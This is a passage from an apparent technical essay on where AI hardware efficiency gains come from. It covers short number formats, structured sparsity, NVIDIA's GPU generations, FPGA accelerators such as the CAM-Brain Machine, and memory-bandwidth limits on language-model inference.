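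Little of this overhead is left. A similar instruction for 8-bit integers reduced its share to 16 percent, and in the 2026 lecture Dally put it at about 11 percent for the GPUs NVIDIA now sells. The National Academies' *Efficiency Through Technology Advancement* (2025), which summarises a workshop talk by Dally, puts it below 10 percent. If the overhead is 11 percent of the total, removing it would make a GPU only 1.12 times as efficient.

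### Shorter numbers

The number of one-bit products in a multiplier grows with the square of the numbers' length, as in long multiplication. Going from 32 bits to 4 cuts it from 32 × 32 = 1,024 to 4 × 4 = 16, a factor of 64. In Horowitz's figures, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 15.5 times as much energy as an 8-bit one, close to the factor of 16 expected from this rule. An adder handles each bit position only once, so its energy grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits.

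Going from 32 bits to 4 cuts the energy of a complete multiply-add by less than 64-fold, because the running total needs more bits than the numbers being multiplied. At 32 bits, a floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules and an addition 0.9, for a total of 4.6. A 4-bit integer multiplication should take about a quarter of the 8-bit figure, or 0.05 picojoules, and adding the product to a 32-bit total takes another 0.1. The saving is 4.6 / 0.15, or about 31-fold, close to the factor of 32 that Dally attributes to the change from 32 to 4 bits. By the same estimate, going from 4 bits to 2 would save only another factor of 1.3, since the addition would then take most of the energy. A design with narrower totals would save somewhat more.

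Measurements also show a smaller saving than the square rule predicts. Dally (2023), in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, reports that a small NVIDIA test chip did 39 trillion operations per joule with 8-bit integers and 91 trillion with 4-bit integers, an improvement of 2.3 times instead of the predicted 4. This is probably partly because the energy needed to move a number is proportional to its length, not to the square of its length. Peak speeds show a similar shortfall, with NVIDIA's B200 only twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

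Short numbers introduce rounding error. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If a whole matrix shares one scale, a few unusually large weights stretch the scale, and most of the other weights are rounded to the few values near zero. The test chip avoids this by giving each group of 64 numbers its own scale. Dally's results for two language networks (BERT) and two image networks (DeiT) show how large the effect is.

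| Network | Accuracy at 32 bits | Loss at 8 bits | Loss at 4 bits, one scale | Loss at 4 bits, scale per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 87.5% | 0 points | 81 points | 0.5 points |
| BERT-Large | 90.9% | 0.1 points | 89 points | 0.8 points |
| DeiT-Small | 79.8% | 0.7 points | 29 points | 3.6 points |
| DeiT-Base | 81.8% | 0.4 points | 25 points | 1.3 points |

4-bit numbers with a single scale ruined both language networks. Giving each group of numbers its own scale kept the losses small, although the smaller image network still lost 3.6 points. All four networks are tiny by current standards, so these results don't establish how much a large language model would lose.

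The B200's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers. This adds half a bit per number, so each number takes 4.5 bits. NVIDIA also replaces the few largest values with a smaller maximum, which leaves finer steps for the others. In the 2026 lecture, Dally said that with the best choice of maximum, four bits are almost as accurate as six would otherwise be.

According to the National Academies, Dally said at the 2024 workshop that NVIDIA's chips lose no accuracy in inference but that precision is harder to reduce in training. The claim about inference comes from the chips' manufacturer, and the DeiT-Small results suggest that it may not hold for every network. NVIDIA's specifications reflect the difficulty with training. Dally lists a rack of 72 B200-generation GPUs at 720 thousand trillion operations per second for training and twice that for inference, so the gain from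 shorter numbers is 16-fold for training rather than 32-fold.

Dally has also proposed logarithmic numbers, which consist only of a sign and an exponent. Multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. With 4 bits, the largest rounding error is 9 percent, compared with 13 percent for floating-point numbers and 33 percent for integers. But Dally said in 2026 that logarithmic numbers had not caught on commercially because floating-point numbers are almost as good. Logarithmic numbers would also save little energy at 4 bits if the multiplication already takes less energy than the addition, as in the estimate above.

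### Skipping zeros

A chip can save work by skipping multiplications by zero, which add nothing to a sum. Developers create zeros by pruning, or removing the least important weights and retraining the network to compensate. Dally and Song Han found in 2015 that pruning could remove most of a network's connections without reducing its accuracy.

Hardware took several more years to benefit from pruning. If the zeroed weights are in irregular positions, the chip has to track where the other weights are, and some multipliers finish before others. Xu and colleagues note that this extra work can cancel the energy savings.

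Structured sparsity solves the problem by fixing the pattern of zeros in advance. In NVIDIA's GPUs since the A100 of 2020, two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. The chip stores the other two, each with a two-bit label for its position, which it uses to pick the matching input. Every group takes two multiplications instead of four, so the multipliers stay in step and the peak speed doubles.

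The saving in memory is smaller, especially when the numbers are short. With 16-bit weights, a group of four shrinks from 64 bits to 36. With 4-bit weights, it shrinks only from 16 bits to 12, because the labels take up as much space as one of the weights. Multiplying the saving from short numbers by the saving from zeros would therefore overstate the reduction in data the chip has to move.

With 8-bit numbers, the H100's peak is 4,000 trillion operations per second for a network that has this pattern and 2,000 trillion for one that doesn't. Dally hopes to exploit patterns with fewer non-zero weights, as well as zeros in the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Those zeros change position with every input, so they don't follow a fixed pattern.

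### NVIDIA's thousandfold gain

NVIDIA's K20X of 2012 had a peak of 3.94 trillion operations per second. The H100 reached 4,000 trillion about ten years later, a 1,015-fold gain. Dally attributes this gain to four factors: number formats (16), complex instructions (12.5), smaller transistors (2.5) and skipping zeros (2). Together they multiply to 1,000, and the three redesign factors (all but smaller transistors) multiply to 400. For the 5,000-fold gain, he uses 32 for number formats and 3 for smaller transistors, and the same values for the other two.

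The individual factors depend partly on what is counted. The Next Platform, a news site, credited precision with a factor of 4 and the architecture with a factor of 100, which also multiply to 400. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the length of the numbers by a factor of 4 and the number of one-bit products in each multiplication by a factor of 16, so both are valid factors for precision.

The sequence of chips provides another test.

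| Chip | Main addition | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 32-bit numbers, single multiply-adds | 3.94 | |
| P100 (2016) | 16-bit numbers, four multiply-adds per instruction | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| V100 (2017) | Block instruction for 16-bit numbers | 125 | 5.9 |
| Quadro 8000 (2018) | Block instruction for 8-bit numbers | 261 | 2.1 |
| A100 (2020) | Skipping zeros | 1,248 | 4.8 |
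| H100 (2022) | 8-bit floating-point numbers | 4,000 | 3.2 |
| B200 (2024) | 4-bit numbers, two pieces of silicon | 20,000 | 5 |

The Quadro 8000 already had 8-bit numbers and complex instructions, so by Dally's factors it should have been at least 16 × 12.5 = 200 times as fast as the K20X, but it was only 66 times as fast. The H100 was 15 times as fast as the Quadro, although skipping zeros and smaller transistors explain at most a factor of 2 × 2.5 = 5. The remaining factor of three probably comes from giving the multipliers more silicon and power, which Dally's list for the decade leaves out. The factors multiply to the right total, but they are better read as estimates of what each change made possible than as measured gains.

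Dally's factors break the fivefold increase in speed from the H100 to the B200 into 2 from 4-bit numbers, 2 from a second piece of silicon and 1.2 from smaller transistors. Only the move to 4-bit numbers is redesign, so specialising the circuits accounts for one doubling.

### Peak speed and speed in use

The K20X could reach its peak with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, whereas the H100 reaches 4,000 trillion operations per second only with 8-bit numbers and zeros arranged in a set pattern. Without the zeros, the gain over the K20X falls from about 1,000-fold to 500-fold. If the program also needs 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, the gain is about 250-fold.

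It also takes time to tune software for a new chip. In the 2026 lecture, Dally said that six months of software tuning alone had made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. At release, the chip therefore ran at no more than 40 percent of the speed it later reached. Comparing a new chip with an older one will underestimate the gain from redesign if only the older chip's software has been tuned, and overestimate it if only the new chip's has.

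NVIDIA's training results show the second error. Dally reported that the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 was when first tested. But software improvements had since made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast, so the new hardware accounts for a roughly 2.7-fold gain, a little below the 3.2-fold increase in peak speed. The 2.7 figure is approximate because both reported speedups are the best of several tasks.

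The gap is wider when a model generates text for a few users, because the chip then spends most of its time reading weights from memory.

### How much is left

Dally said at the 2024 workshop that number formats and complex instructions were "largely mined out", and that the next gains would come from making better use of zeros. A year earlier, the slides of *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* had concluded more optimistically that several orders of magnitude could still be gained, though with increasing difficulty. Those gains included lower voltages and moving data shorter distances, as well as more efficient arithmetic.

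NVIDIA's test chip, a more specialised design, managed at best 95.6 trillion operations per joule, about ten times Dally's figure of 9 trillion for the H100. But this compares 4-bit arithmetic on the test chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the H100. At 8 bits the advantage was about fourfold, and part of it came from running the test chip at a very low voltage. At that voltage its clock runs at 152 million cycles per second instead of 1.76 billion, so matching the chip's full speed at this efficiency would take almost twelve times as much silicon. The test chip also has no main memory to power.

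In a similar accelerator from NVIDIA's research group, arithmetic already used 47 percent of the energy. If everything else used no energy, the design would be only 1 / 0.47 = 2.1 times as efficient. Any larger gain would require more efficient arithmetic.

For inference on a current GPU that already uses 4-bit numbers and structured zeros, the remaining savings are roughly the product of four factors. Removing the last instruction overhead would give a factor of 1.12. Going from 4 bits to 2 would give between 1.3 (the estimate based on Horowitz's figures) and 2.3 (if the test chip's ratio held for another halving), assuming the network still works with only four possible values per number. Keeping one of every four weights instead of two would give a factor of 2, and skipping zeros between layers perhaps another 2.

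Multiplied together, these gains come to about a factor of 3 without the zeros between layers and 10 with everything included. This is consistent with the tenfold gain Dally expects from zeros, number formats and data movement together. Another thousandfold gain for inference would therefore require at least a factor of 100 from outside specialised digital arithmetic. Developers who train with 8-bit numbers and no structured zeros could gain up to another factor of four from circuits in existing chips, if they found training methods that tolerate shorter numbers and structured zeros.

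## Gains from field-programmable gate arrays

Specialised circuits save energy only on the operations their designers planned for. With an FPGA, an engineer can build a circuit for a single program and replace it the next day, much as Moravec imagined for his rewired PDP-10. But the parts that make an FPGA reconfigurable take up most of the chip, so a custom circuit on an FPGA has to make up for this overhead before it yields a net gain.

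### Lookup tables and switched wiring

Most of an FPGA's logic consists of lookup tables, small memories that can replace any group of gates with the same inputs. For example, adding one position of two binary numbers takes three inputs: the two digits and the carry from the previous position. One lookup table stores the sum digit for each of the eight possible input combinations (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1), and another stores the new carry (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). The inputs select which stored bit each table outputs. Sixteen such pairs in a chain add two 16-bit numbers. With different contents, the same tables could compare two numbers or form part of a multiplier.

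Each table has a flip-flop next to it, a one-bit store that holds the result until the next clock tick. A grid of wires connects the tables, with transistor switches where the wires meet. Each switch has a stored bit that keeps it open or closed. The engineer configures the chip by loading a file called a bitstream, which sets the contents of every table and the position of every switch.

A stored bit usually takes six transistors, so the 16 bits for one position of the adder take 96, while a fixed adder needs about 28 per position. The wiring takes up even more space. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) modelled a commercial FPGA and found that lookup tables and flip-flops filled 3.4 percent of the area of a logic block and its wiring. Most of the rest was used to make the connections programmable. The switches and longer wires also slow signals and take energy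 to charge.

### The gap between FPGAs and fixed circuits

Kuon and Rose measured the total overhead by compiling the same circuits for an Altera FPGA and for an ASIC, both on 90-nanometre processes. Some of the circuits could use the fixed multipliers and memories that FPGA makers build into their chips to reduce the overhead. The table gives the average ratio of the FPGA's measurements to the ASIC's. Dynamic power is the power a circuit uses for switching, as opposed to leakage.

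| Parts of the FPGA used | Area | Delay | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables and flip-flops only | 35 | 3.4 | 14 |
| Also fixed multipliers | 25 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Also fixed memories | 33 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Also both | 18 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

The area ratio varied widely around its average, from 17 to 54 for circuits made only of lookup tables and flip-flops. The delay ratios are for the fastest FPGAs on sale. With the slowest, the delay ratio for these circuits rises from 3.4 to 4.6. Kuon and Rose estimated that a design using every fixed block on the chip would need only about 4.7 times the area of an ASIC.

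The penalties in area and speed multiply, so a circuit that is 35 times as large and 3.4 times as slow does about 1/120 as much work per second for the same amount of silicon. That penalty would reduce the 5,600-fold gain in additions from Moravec's rewired PDP-10 to about 47-fold.

The gap is smaller for neural networks, which can make good use of fixed multipliers. *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure* (Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz, 2018) compares three published FPGA designs for image-recognition networks with the same designs compiled for a 28-nanometre ASIC. On average, the FPGA versions needed 8.7 times the area and were 4.3 times slower, so they did about 38 times less work per unit of silicon. When both versions had to fetch data through the same slow memory connection, the average speed gap fell to a factor of 2, because the ASIC spent more of its time waiting for data.

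These figures probably understate the advantage of a fixed chip, because Boutros and colleagues kept designs that suited the FPGA. Google's first TPU had almost 17 times as many multiply-add units as Catapult, Microsoft's FPGA system for data centres, and ran at 3.5 times the clock speed, so its peak rate was about 60 times higher.

### The CAM-Brain Machine

One of the most ambitious attempts to build an artificial brain from FPGAs began in 1993 at ATR, a research laboratory near Kyoto. Hugo de Garis wanted the brain to have a billion artificial neurons by 2001. He planned to evolve its networks in small modules rather than design or train them. A genetic algorithm would generate many random versions of a module, test them, keep the best, and combine and mutate those to produce the next generation.

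The modules were cellular automata, grids of cells that all update at once according to the states of their neighbours. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes a module as a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 cells. Each cell can be a neuron, part of an axon (which carries signals away from a neuron), part of a dendrite (which carries signals to it) or blank. Evolving one module takes up to 60,000 tests, each of which updates all 13,824 cells up to 1,000 times, for a total of up to about 829 billion cell updates.

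The team first evolved modules on the CAM-8, a machine that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built for cellular automata in 1989. The CAM-8 performed about 200 million cell updates per second and took up to 69 minutes to evolve each module. At that rate, evolving a simple brain of 10,000 modules would take about 500 days. Running the finished brain would also be too slow, since the CAM-8 could update each module only 1.4 times a second. The team therefore set out to build a machine 500 times as fast.

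De Garis chose FPGAs because they could run every cell as a separate circuit, but the cells had to be very simple to fit. De Garis and Korkin explain in *An artificial brain* (2001) that an earlier three-dimensional model with 8-bit signals needed more than 60,000 rules, far too many to build into a circuit. The new model used single-bit signals. Each signal arriving at a neuron added one to or subtracted one from a small counter, and the neuron fired when the counter passed a threshold, usually two. The inputs had no adjustable weights apart from this choice of sign. De Garis and Korkin acknowledged that these restrictions made it harder to evolve useful circuits, but considered the results adequate for most purposes.

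The CAM-Brain Machine used 72 Xilinx FPGAs with 192 cells on each, enough for exactly one module. All the cells updated at every clock tick, and the clock could run at 8.25, 9.42 or 11 million ticks per second, giving 114, 130 or 152 billion updates per second. By this calculation, the machine was between 570 and 760 times as fast as the CAM-8, exceeding its goal of 500 times the CAM-8's rate. A full run of 829 billion updates would take 5.5 seconds at the highest speed, so the advertised time of about one second per module applied only to shorter runs.

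Some of this gain came from newer chips. If chips doubled in performance every two years, they improved about 32-fold between 1989 and 1999, which leaves a factor of about 24 for the new design and any difference in the number of chips.

De Garis and colleagues also estimated that the machine could do the work of 1,000 to 10,000 personal computers with 400-megahertz Pentium II processors. This implies that a Pentium II needed between 2.6 and 26 clock ticks per cell update. A CPU does this work inefficiently because it spends whole instructions on operations that involve only a few bits. The machine had 72 FPGAs, so each did the work of 14 to 140 PCs. A machine cost about $500,000, so if a PC cost $1,000, the gain per dollar was only 2-fold to 20-fold. The machine drew one kilowatt, so if a PC drew 100 watts, the gain per joule was larger, at 100-fold to 1,000-fold.

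The machine's 72 FPGAs held only one module at a time. To run a whole brain, the machine loaded thousands of modules in turn from memory, updated each for a few ticks and saved its output signals. According to the 2000 description, a brain could have at most 32,768 modules with 38 million neurons. Later versions allowed 64,000 modules with about 75 million. The team estimated that controlling a robot required at least 500 updates of each module per second. At 130 billion cell updates per second, the machine could update each module about 940 times per second in a brain of 10,000 modules. In a brain of 64,000 modules, a thirteenth of the planned size, it could manage only about 150, which was too slow to control a robot.

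Faster evolution also shifted the bottleneck to human design work and simulation. De Garis and Korkin expected an engineer to need half an hour to decide what each module should do and how to score it. For 64,000 modules, this comes to 32,000 hours of human work, whereas the machine would take less than five days to evolve them all. The brain was supposed to control a robot kitten, whose movements the team planned to evolve in ordinary simulation software. The FPGAs could not speed up this simulation, and testing movements on a real robot would have been even slower.

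According to de Garis's account, which Broderick (2002) reposted in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, the project ended in 2001 when the Brussels laboratory Starlab went bankrupt. Starlab had bought one of the four machines and received it in the summer of 2000, but the power supply and air conditioning were inadequate at first. Starlab then failed to pay the full price, and the machine's designer switched it off over the internet. De Garis had seen the machine running for only about a month, although he wrote that it evolved modules in a few seconds.

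The published examples of evolved modules came from software simulations. They included a timer, a circuit that tells two patterns apart and a detector for moving lines. Nobody demonstrated a large brain made of such modules, or a kitten controlled by one. The team also didn't show that its one-bit networks could do as much as ordinary neural networks on the same hardware, so the machine's speed in cell updates is no evidence of an equal gain in intelligence.

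### NEC's array and its four baselines

A 2008 project at NEC Laboratories shows more clearly how the gain depends on the choice of baseline. *A Massively Parallel Digital Learning Processor*, by Graf, Cadambi and colleagues, describes an array of 128 multiply-add units on one FPGA and 256 on two. The team used it to train a support vector machine, a program that learns to separate two classes of examples, on 60,000 images of handwritten digits.

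The FPGA did the main calculation, comparing images by multiplying and adding their pixel values, while a CPU did the rest. The multiply-add units ran at only 115 MHz, about a nineteenth of the CPU's clock rate, but they all worked at once, and each group of 32 had its own memory. The inputs had only four bits each, which barely affected accuracy on the digits but lowered it by about half a percentage point on a harder set of images.

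| Baseline | Training time or speed | Gain with one FPGA | Gain with two FPGAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, ordinary instructions | 754 seconds | 19 | 36 |
| CPU, parallel instructions | 240 seconds | 6 | 11 |
| GPU with 128 processors | 7.4 billion multiply-adds per second | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Cluster of 48 dual-core computers | 54 billion multiply-adds per second | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The same machine was 36 times as fast as a CPU or 1.3 times as fast as a GPU, depending on the CPU's software and the number of FPGAs. One FPGA drew 9 watts and the GPU 80, so the FPGA did about 11 times as many multiply-adds per joule. However, the GPU used floating-point numbers while the FPGA used shorter ones, and the FPGA's power figure excludes its supporting CPU. Lower precision accounts for part of the saving, so a forecast that treated it and the FPGA's advantage as separate gains would count that part twice.

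### Brainwave and the spread of short number formats

Microsoft used FPGAs on a much larger scale. Its Project Brainwave ran neural networks in real time for the Bing search engine and the Azure cloud service, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). It split networks too large for one chip across several. The engineers could also choose their own number format, and Boutros and colleagues report that Brainwave used 8- or 9-bit floating-point numbers without losing accuracy.

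This advantage didn't last. In Brainwave's format, a group of numbers shares one exponent, so each number takes fewer bits. *Cruella* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers refined this idea into an industry standard that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs now support directly. An FPGA can adopt a new format years before a fixed chip does, but the makers of fixed chips can add the format once it is popular.

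### Language models on FPGAs

Most work on FPGAs for language models concerns generating one text at a time. This task suits FPGAs because its speed depends more on reading weights from memory than on arithmetic. AMD's V80 FPGA and NVIDIA's A100 GPU are both made on 7-nanometre processes. According to *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the A100 has 59 times the V80's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic and 25 times its rate for 8-bit integers, but only about 2.4 times its memory bandwidth.

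The table below compares FPGAs with GPUs on this task. It includes results from the 2026 survey, He and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Liu's *SymbolicLight V2* (2026). A value above 1 favours the FPGA.

| FPGA | GPU baseline | Weights in the model | Relative speed | Relative tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U280 | V100S | 7 billion | | 6.0 |
| VHK158 | A100 | 7 billion | 1.2 | |
| Best designs before 2025 | A100, optimised software | 7 billion | 0.16 to 0.5 | About 1 or less |
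| V80 | A100, 4-bit weights | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | At least 3.05 |
| U55C | A40, 4-bit weights | 1 to 20 billion | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| U50C | RTX 5090, 32-bit numbers | 194 million | | 9.2 |

The results for the U280 and the VHK158 come from FlightLLM, one of the best-known FPGA designs for language models. He et al. found that better software made the A100 2.4 times as fast and 3.3 times as energy-efficient on a model of the same size. With this software, the GPU was 2 to 6.4 times as fast as FlightLLM and a similar FPGA design, and used no more energy. The FPGAs' earlier lead came partly from poorly tuned GPU software.

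He and colleagues then tried to make up for the V80's weak arithmetic by replacing most multiplications with results stored in tables. Their design divides the inputs and weights into pairs of numbers and rounds each pair to the nearest of a few typical pairs. For example, it might round the input (6, 3) to (6, 2). With the weights (1, 3), the table then gives 1×6 + 3×2 = 12 instead of the correct 1×6 + 3×3 = 15. With 64 typical input pairs and 16 typical weight pairs, each table needs only 1,024 entries, and many weights share it.

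This method suits FPGAs because they have many small memories spread among their circuits. It also adds errors, which lowered the model's score on a difficult set of exam questions from 33.1 to 30.8 percent. The V80 was 10 percent faster than an A100 GPU using 4-bit weights, but He and colleagues estimated that it would be 20 percent slower on a model with 32 billion weights, because the GPU uses its memory bandwidth more efficiently on larger models.

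Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at the company HyperAccel, tested the main attraction of FPGAs, their support for new number formats. They reprogrammed a U55C to multiply 4-bit weights in the new standard format directly by 16-bit inputs, which made it 1.15 to 1.87 times as fast as with 16-bit weights. NVIDIA's A40, an older GPU without built-in support for the format, can read the 4-bit weights and convert them in software, so it saves the same memory traffic. The A40 was 2.7 times as fast as the FPGA on short texts.

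The FPGA used less energy per token because it drew about a fifth of the GPU's power. On texts of 16,000 tokens, its average energy advantage fell from 1.75-fold to 1.18-fold. Supporting the new format took up so much of the chip that the researchers had to halve the unit for other operations.

The largest factor in the table, 9.2, has the weakest baseline. Liu's FPGA used integers, while the GPU used 32-bit floating point and wasn't running in its most efficient tested configuration. The model was also less accurate than a conventional one trained on the same budget. Comparing versions of Liu's FPGA design better isolates the effect of the redesign. Skipping weights that would be multiplied by zero, and loading only the part of the model's short-term memory in use, cut energy per token by 28 percent, a gain of about 1.4-fold.

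Other reported gains are not measured against a GPU. *SpeedLLM* (2025) reports a speedup of up to 4.8 times over an unoptimised version of the same FPGA design, running a model with 15 million weights. Energy efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.18.

Some researchers combine FPGAs with GPUs. In *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026), an FPGA takes over steps that mostly search or read stored data, and a GPU does the rest. This reduced energy use by a factor of 1.07 to 1.65 for most methods, and by 4.66 for one.

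### What to count in a projection

FPGAs show gains of a hundredfold or more over ordinary CPU software on tasks made up of many independent operations on a few bits each. GPUs already avoid most of a CPU's instruction overhead in matrix multiplication, so FPGAs gain only a small factor over them, or nothing. In a slide at an FPGA workshop, Borras (2026) described GPUs as "close to perfect" for standard neural networks and language models.

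A forecaster who starts from a current GPU and expects AI to keep relying on matrix multiplication should therefore add little for FPGAs. The evidence supports perhaps a twofold or threefold energy saving, and no gain in speed, when a model with a few billion weights generates a single text. This saving should not be multiplied by the gains from specialised circuits, because both come from removing instruction overhead and using numbers with fewer bits.

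If general intelligence needed a very different algorithm, such as one that works on single bits, FPGAs could have a large advantage over GPUs. But once the algorithm was settled, an ASIC could do the same work with less silicon and energy, which is why Bitcoin miners moved from FPGAs to ASICs. Reconfigurable wiring adds a lasting gain only if programs keep changing faster than factories can produce new chips.

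### Where FPGAs are still useful, and why GPUs took over training

FPGAs remain useful when a system has to respond quickly to single inputs. Data can flow straight from one circuit to the next without waiting for a batch, and the chip can connect directly to many kinds of sensor. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, use small neural networks on FPGAs to recognise particles.

FPGAs are also cheaper in small numbers, since the buyer does not have to pay to design and manufacture a new chip. *SpeedLLM* puts the price of a U280 at about $8,000. Suppose an ASIC for the same job costs $40 million to develop and $500 each to make. The ASIC becomes cheaper after about 5,300 units, or sooner if each one replaces several FPGAs. A design that changes every year may never reach that number. However, FPGA users depend on their supplier. Xilinx stopped making the chips used in the CAM-Brain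 Machine, and de Garis and Korkin found the company's newer chips less suitable because engineers could not reconfigure them in such small pieces.

Training rarely needs a quick response to a single input and runs in large batches, so a GPU's much higher peak rate matters more than memory bandwidth. Training also needs more precise numbers, which removes part of the FPGA's advantage in handling short ones. Boutros and colleagues add that researchers could train new networks on GPUs with little effort, using ready-made software such as TensorFlow and NVIDIA's libraries. Designing an efficient FPGA circuit required specialised hardware knowledge, and a researcher who changed the network might have to change the circuit as well.

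## Moving data, and chips that hold one model in their wiring

More efficient arithmetic can save only the time and energy that a system spends on arithmetic. When a language model writes text for a few users, most of the time and energy goes to fetching numbers from memory. Designers have responded with faster memory, memory on the processor chip and, most radically, chips with a model's weights permanently wired in.

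### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the unimproved part of a job limits the total gain. If an improvement makes a share *p* of the time or energy *s* times smaller, then

total gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose arithmetic takes 20 percent of a system's energy. Circuits that do the arithmetic with a tenth of the energy would reduce the total to 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of the original, a 1.22-fold gain in efficiency. Even if arithmetic took no energy, the gain would be only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. A thousandfold total gain is possible only if the unchanged parts used less than a thousandth of the original energy.

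### The roofline model

A chip can't work faster than its arithmetic units allow, or faster than its memory supplies them with numbers. The roofline model compares these two limits, using the number of operations the program does for each byte it reads:

maximum speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

On a graph of speed against operations per byte, the memory limit is a rising line and the arithmetic limit is a flat one, so together they look like the edge of a roof.

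Google's TPU v7 can do about 2,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 7.37 trillion bytes per second from memory, which is about 312 operations for each byte. If a program does fewer operations per byte than that, its speed is limited by how fast the chip can read memory.

A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each occupies 70 GB. To write one token for one user, the chip reads all 70 GB and does 140 billion operations, or two per byte. The reading takes 9.5 milliseconds, which allows about 105 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes only 0.06 milliseconds and can happen during the reading, so even infinitely fast multipliers would not raise the speed. Doubling the memory bandwidth or storing the weights in 4 bits would double it.

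The result is different when the model reads a user's question, because it can process all the question's tokens together. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) calls this phase "prefill" and the writing of the answer "decode". Prefill resembles training and is often limited by arithmetic, so more efficient arithmetic does help there.

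### Many users and stored context

Batching raises the number of operations per byte because all users share each read of the weights. With 156 users, the 70-billion-weight model does 312 operations per byte and reaches the TPU's arithmetic limit of about 16,400 tokens per second.

However, each user's text also takes up memory. For every earlier token, a language model stores numbers (called keys and values) that it uses to relate new tokens to old ones. Users can't share these numbers as they share the weights. If a model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token, it needs 164 kilobytes per token, or 1.64 GB for a context of 10,000 tokens. The chip has to read all 1.64 GB for each new token.

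| Users | Tokens per second per user, no context | Total | Tokens per second per user, 10,000-token contexts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 103 | 103 |
| 16 | 105 | 1,700 | 77 | 1,200 |
| 64 | 105 | 6,700 | 42 | 2,700 |
| 156 | 105 | 16,400 | Does not fit | |

The TPU has 192 GB of memory, so after loading the weights it has room for about 74 such contexts. Even with that many, multiplying by the weights uses only about 17 percent of its peak arithmetic speed.

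Newer models make sharing harder in another way. In a "mixture of experts", each token uses only a few of many blocks of weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, for example, uses 4 of the 128 blocks in each layer. With 64 users, the chip therefore reads each block for only two tokens on average.

Software can give a single user some of the benefit of a batch. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the predictions are right, the chip reads the large model's weights once for several tokens.

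### The energy of fetching a number

According to Horowitz's figures, reading 32 bits from main memory takes 6,400 times as much energy as adding two 32-bit integers and about 700 times as much as adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers.

Modern AI chips use less energy to move data because their memory is closer to the processor. According to Ma and Patterson, a current stack of high-bandwidth memory delivers 1,638 GB per second and draws 40 watts, which works out at 24 picojoules per byte. Multiplying and adding one 8-bit weight takes about 0.7 picojoules on an H100 at peak speed.

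For the model with 70 billion weights, generating a token for one user therefore takes about 1.7 joules for memory and 0.05 for arithmetic, so arithmetic that used no energy would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.03. With 64 users and contexts of 10,000 tokens, memory takes 0.07 joules per token and arithmetic still takes 0.05, so the improvement would be a factor of about 1.7, or less after counting the energy for cooling and for links between chips.

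These proportions are likely to shift further towards memory. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of NVIDIA's GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The capacity of ordinary memory chips used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling will take more than ten years.

### Faster and closer memory

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of up to 16 memory chips that sits beside the processor and connects to it through as many as 2,048 pins. The bandwidth of one stack rose 16-fold, from 128 GB per second in 2013 to 2,048 GB per second in 2026. But taller stacks are difficult to manufacture. Ma and Patterson found that the price of high-bandwidth memory, per unit of capacity and of bandwidth, rose by 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, while older standard memory became cheaper.

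They recommend research on stacks of flash memory, the kind used in phones and memory cards. A stack could hold 512 GB instead of 48 GB at the same bandwidth. Flash wears out with frequent writes, so it suits weights better than a growing context. It also takes microseconds to respond and uses about twice as much energy per byte, and reading a full stack takes about 0.3 seconds. Flash stacks would make it cheaper to store a huge mixture of experts, but they would not speed up a model that uses all its weights for every token.

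The companies Groq and Cerebras instead put the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip. Cerebras makes each chip from most of a silicon wafer. Willison (2024) describes its WSE-3 as 57 times the size of an H100, with 44 GB of on-chip memory. Cerebras's service generated 1,800 tokens per second with an 8-billion-weight model and 450 with a 70-billion-weight one. At 16 bits per weight, the larger model needs at least four of these chips.

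A Groq 3 chip has only 500 MB of SRAM but can read it at 150 TB per second, according to NVIDIA, which now sells the chip. The 70 GB model would fill 140 of these chips. Each chip could read its share in 3.3 microseconds, so passing a token through all of them in sequence would take about 0.47 milliseconds of reading. That allows roughly 2,100 tokens per second for one user, 20 times as many as the TPU but on 140 times as many chips. If every chip worked on a different user's token, the total would be about 2,100 tokens per second per chip, less than the TPU produces with 64 users. The model would also leave no room for the users' contexts.

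Ma and Patterson conclude that on-chip memory alone isn't enough, and note that both companies later had to add external memory. NVIDIA took on Groq's technology in a $20 billion deal (The Next Platform, *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026). NVIDIA now combines racks of 256 Groq chips with racks of its own Rubin GPUs. The GPUs process the question and the stored context, and the Groq chips do most of the multiplications by weights.

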